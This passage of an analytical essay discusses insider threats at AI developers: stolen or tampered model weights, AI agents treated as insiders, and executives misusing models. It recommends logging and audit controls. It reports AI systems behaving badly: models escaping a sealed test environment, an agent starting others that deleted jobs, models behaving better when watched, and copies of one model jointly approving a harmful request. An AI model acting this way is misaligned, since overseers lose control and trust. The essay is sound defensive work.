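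Published cases will be a biased test of this prediction, because a company can more easily keep a theft quiet if it caught the thief through its own log. A regulator could correct for this by also counting unpublished cases. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers report insider security breaches in a confidential annex, because a public account of the defences could help future thieves.

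### Why weights may be harder to protect than records

Stolen model weights leave their owner's control, as a stolen customer list does, but a thief can also keep running the weights to do new work on machines where the developer has no log. The log entry for the copying may be the last one the developer gets, so if it is missing, there may be no later entry to make up for it.

The owner may also have no reason to suspect a theft, because copying a model doesn't change how it works or make any customer's balance wrong. Unreleased models have no customers who might notice strange behaviour. Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model internally for six weeks before announcing it, and according to thezvi, the company has since built a somewhat more capable model that it plans to keep for internal use.

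A developer could try hiding a slightly different mark in each authorised copy of the weights, so that a leaked copy would point to its source. Fictitious customers in a mailing list similarly reveal that the list was stolen. But Zhang and colleagues note that people can erase the marks in weights by training the model further, or by training a new model on the original's answers. They are also useless if the thief keeps the copy private.

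Tampering is also harder to recognise. An auditor can check a salary against a signed approval, but nobody can check a model's weights that way, and training is supposed to change them. A hash would show that someone had altered a finished model, but not that an engineer had slipped harmful examples into the training data a month earlier. Delaney and colleagues warn that people or models could corrupt the training of later models, with effects that might compound over time and be difficult to detect.

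Finally, the staff who need monitoring often build the monitoring tools. A bank's DBAs rarely write its monitoring software, but an AI developer's engineers may write the job scheduler, the storage system and the code that logs both. An engineer could stop the logging of one kind of job by changing one line. Code review is the obvious defence, but AI has greatly increased the amount of code to review. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Claude now writes a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merges into its production systems.

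### Why they may be easier to protect

DBAs need to look inside a payroll database to repair it, but hardly anyone needs to look inside a weight file that way. Most research consists of running a model, measuring it or training it further, and software can do all of these for an engineer who has no permission to copy the file. Delaney and colleagues distinguish between people who can send a model requests, people who can train it further and people who can reach the weights themselves, and recommend reporting roughly how many are in each group. Their recommendation covers the weights of retired but still capable models, which staff might otherwise overlook. A company with 1,000 people in the first group and 15 in the last could watch all 15 closely.

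The size of model weights also helps protect them. If each of the 8.4 million records Sullivan stole took up 500 bytes, they totaled about 4 gigabytes. A model with 2 terabytes of weights is nearly 500 times as large, so limits on transfer speed work much better. These limits don't stop someone who can plug in a disk, because one portable drive can hold the entire file. Storing each number less precisely can also shrink the file to about a quarter of its size, though the model may work less well.

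The thief then needs hardware. Holding 2 terabytes of weights would take at least 11 AI chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each, or three if the thief had compressed the file to a quarter of its size. An engineer with a grudge is unlikely to have these chips at home but might be able to rent them. A foreign state or a rival company may already have thousands, so hardware is a weak barrier against the most dangerous buyers.

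AI developers can also build their controls in early. Fujitsu had run Horizon for about a decade before it kept any log of its privileged users. AI developers often add new computing clusters, which gives them repeated chances to improve their controls. But new systems can quickly become disorganized. Anthropic found that by spring 2026 it was producing training tasks faster than it could check them, and that accumulated messy code had caused misconfigurations. In April it froze all changes to these tasks for about a month while it rebuilt the system, and it flagged problems in more than 10% of the tasks.

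The database comparison therefore probably overstates the danger that a lone engineer will send the weights out over the network. It understates the danger that someone will misuse a model on the company's own machines, where large files and scarce chips aren't obstacles.

### AI agents with an engineer's access

AI developers now give agents much of the access that their engineers have. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that organisations should treat such agents as potential insider threats. It defines an insider as someone or something with authorised access whose actions do damage, whether or not the harm is intended. An AI agent can meet this definition, but most of the US government's rules on insiders refer to "a person" or "personnel", so the programmes that enforce them may not cover agents.

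Pistillo and colleagues wrote about government agencies, but their argument applies at least as well to the companies that build AI models. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's models escaped from a sealed test environment by using a previously unknown flaw.

The memorandum by Pistillo and colleagues goes too far in calling the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk that people pose. Some of the differences make agents easier to control. A developer can put the same model through thousands of simulated temptations before giving it any access, which it can't do with a new engineer. Everything an agent does also passes through software that can log it. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge, though, that test results may not carry over to real work. A model may also behave better when it can tell it is being tested.

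Other differences make agents harder to control. The threat of prison doesn't deter them, and they can do a month of an engineer's work before anyone reads the log. Copies of one model also share its weaknesses, so if one copy asks to move the weights, a second approves the request and a third reviews the log, all three may make the same mistake. The company would get more protection from a person, or from a different model that another team runs.

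Agents also make attribution harder. A useful log entry has to identify the agent, the person who set its task and any other agents that passed the work along. When one of Anthropic's agents started others that then deleted jobs, investigators would have learned little about how the deletion happened from a log that recorded only the last agent's name.

Delaney and colleagues assess any insider, human or AI, by whether they have the means, motive and opportunity to do harm. They expect that as models improve, developers will be less able to count on them lacking the means. Logs and access controls restrict opportunity, but a model that is better at computer security than the staff may find holes in those controls. A developer would then have to rely increasingly on the model having no motive to do harm, which is difficult to verify.

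### When leadership directs the misuse

Most controls in the database record assume that the organisation wants to stop the insider. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a hypothetical company where this is false. An executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to the next AI system and, without oversight, begin to use it to gain power for themselves. In the extreme case, they attempt a coup. Coups have traditionally needed many conspirators, but AI systems could do much of their work, including analysing intelligence and developing cyberweapons.

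The number of people involved matters because each of them might refuse or report the plan. If the plan needs 50 people and each has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. If AI systems replace 45 of them, the chance falls to about 10%. Twitter's security staff were able to frustrate their new owner's order in 2022 because the owner needed them to carry it out.

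Giving the log to a separate team inside the company doesn't solve this problem. That team can keep the log away from a DBA because a manager above them both supports the arrangement. If that manager or the chief executive is behind the misuse, they can replace the team, declare the project too secret to log or order an exemption. In most companies, Saltzer and Schroeder's questions about O'Hara eventually lead to the chief executive.

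An honest custodian with a complete log might still see nothing wrong, because the executive's researchers have permission to use the model and their sessions would match approved requests. The log would show heavy use, but the custodian would have to guess its purpose.

The database record is little help in estimating how likely a coup is, because nearly all of its insiders acted against their employers. The nearest examples are the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, where leaders falsified their own companies' accounts. The people behind a coup would also need chips, electricity and engineers to keep everything running, and the board or the government might step in. Still, a coup could do far more harm than the theft of a customer list, so it deserves attention even if it is improbable.

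Copies of the log would have to go to someone the leadership can't dismiss, such as a regulator or an outside auditor. Being outside the company is not enough, as Enron's auditors showed, particularly when the auditor depends on the company for income. AVERI, an organisation that promotes independent audits of AI companies, refuses cash from the leading developers and their executives, according to Mint Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), and took no payment for an audit involving Google DeepMind. It favours secure enclaves, isolated systems where auditors can examine confidential material without the company having to share everything.

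Auditors can't yet promise to catch a company that sets out to deceive them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define four levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing* and place the best current practice at the lowest. They judged the top two levels not yet feasible, and only the highest would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the company.

Records of computing power could help, because running a powerful model at scale takes many chips. When a developer rents its chips, the cloud provider's bills are a second record that the developer's leaders don't control. If the provider bills for 100,000 chip-hours in a day and the developer's logs account for 92,000, an auditor can ask what happened to the other 8,000. The comparison would miss a project that the developer's leaders disguised as routine training, and it would be much weaker at a developer that owns its data centres.

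### Which controls the record favours, and what they would cost

Tying every job to a named person should come first, because researchers would hardly notice the change once it was in place. Engineers would have to change the scheduler and the weight store so that each job gets its own short-lived credential naming the person who submitted it. This would not catch someone who hid a command in shared code, so the company would also need to record exactly which version of the code each job ran.

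Exemptions from safeguards should expire automatically and should not turn off logging. If each of the 200 researchers' 600 exemptions a year took ten minutes of the researcher's time and ten of an approver's, the total would be 200 hours. The bigger problem would be that an experiment would occasionally stop overnight because its exemption had expired, but a warning the day before could usually prevent this.

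A separate team should hold the log and test its reviewers with planted reads. Checking 20 randomly chosen reads of weights a day, at 15 minutes each, would take five hours, less than one full-time job. Researchers would lose some privacy and occasionally have to explain themselves. They would probably resent this less if the reviewers also checked the executives' accounts.

Removing direct access to the weights would do the most to prevent theft, as the experience of Google and Apple suggests, but it would also slow research the most. Researchers who study a model's inner workings need to try operations that nobody has built into an approved tool. If they had to request permission for these, and ten requests a day each held someone up for two hours, the company would lose about 5,000 hours over 250 working days, roughly the time of three researchers. It could reduce the delay by letting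 them run new code freely on machines that hold the weights but can't send files out. Researchers should rarely need to copy weights off those machines, so the company could require a second person's approval for every copy without slowing much research.

Controls take more work when a company adds them late. If the 150 product engineers Anthropic reassigned in 2026 each spent two months on the new work, they spent 25 person-years in total. Anthropic says researchers also temporarily left model training to help.

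Sending copies of the log outside the company would take little of the researchers' time, but it would put secrets at risk. Even if the log contained no weights, a rival could learn from its list of training jobs how large the next model is and when it will be ready. A developer could reduce this risk by giving the outsider only a daily hash and keeping the log itself for on-site inspections, but then the outsider would not see misuse as it happened. Developers may be slow to volunteer for either form of outside custody, because the leaders who would have to approve it are among the people it is meant to check.
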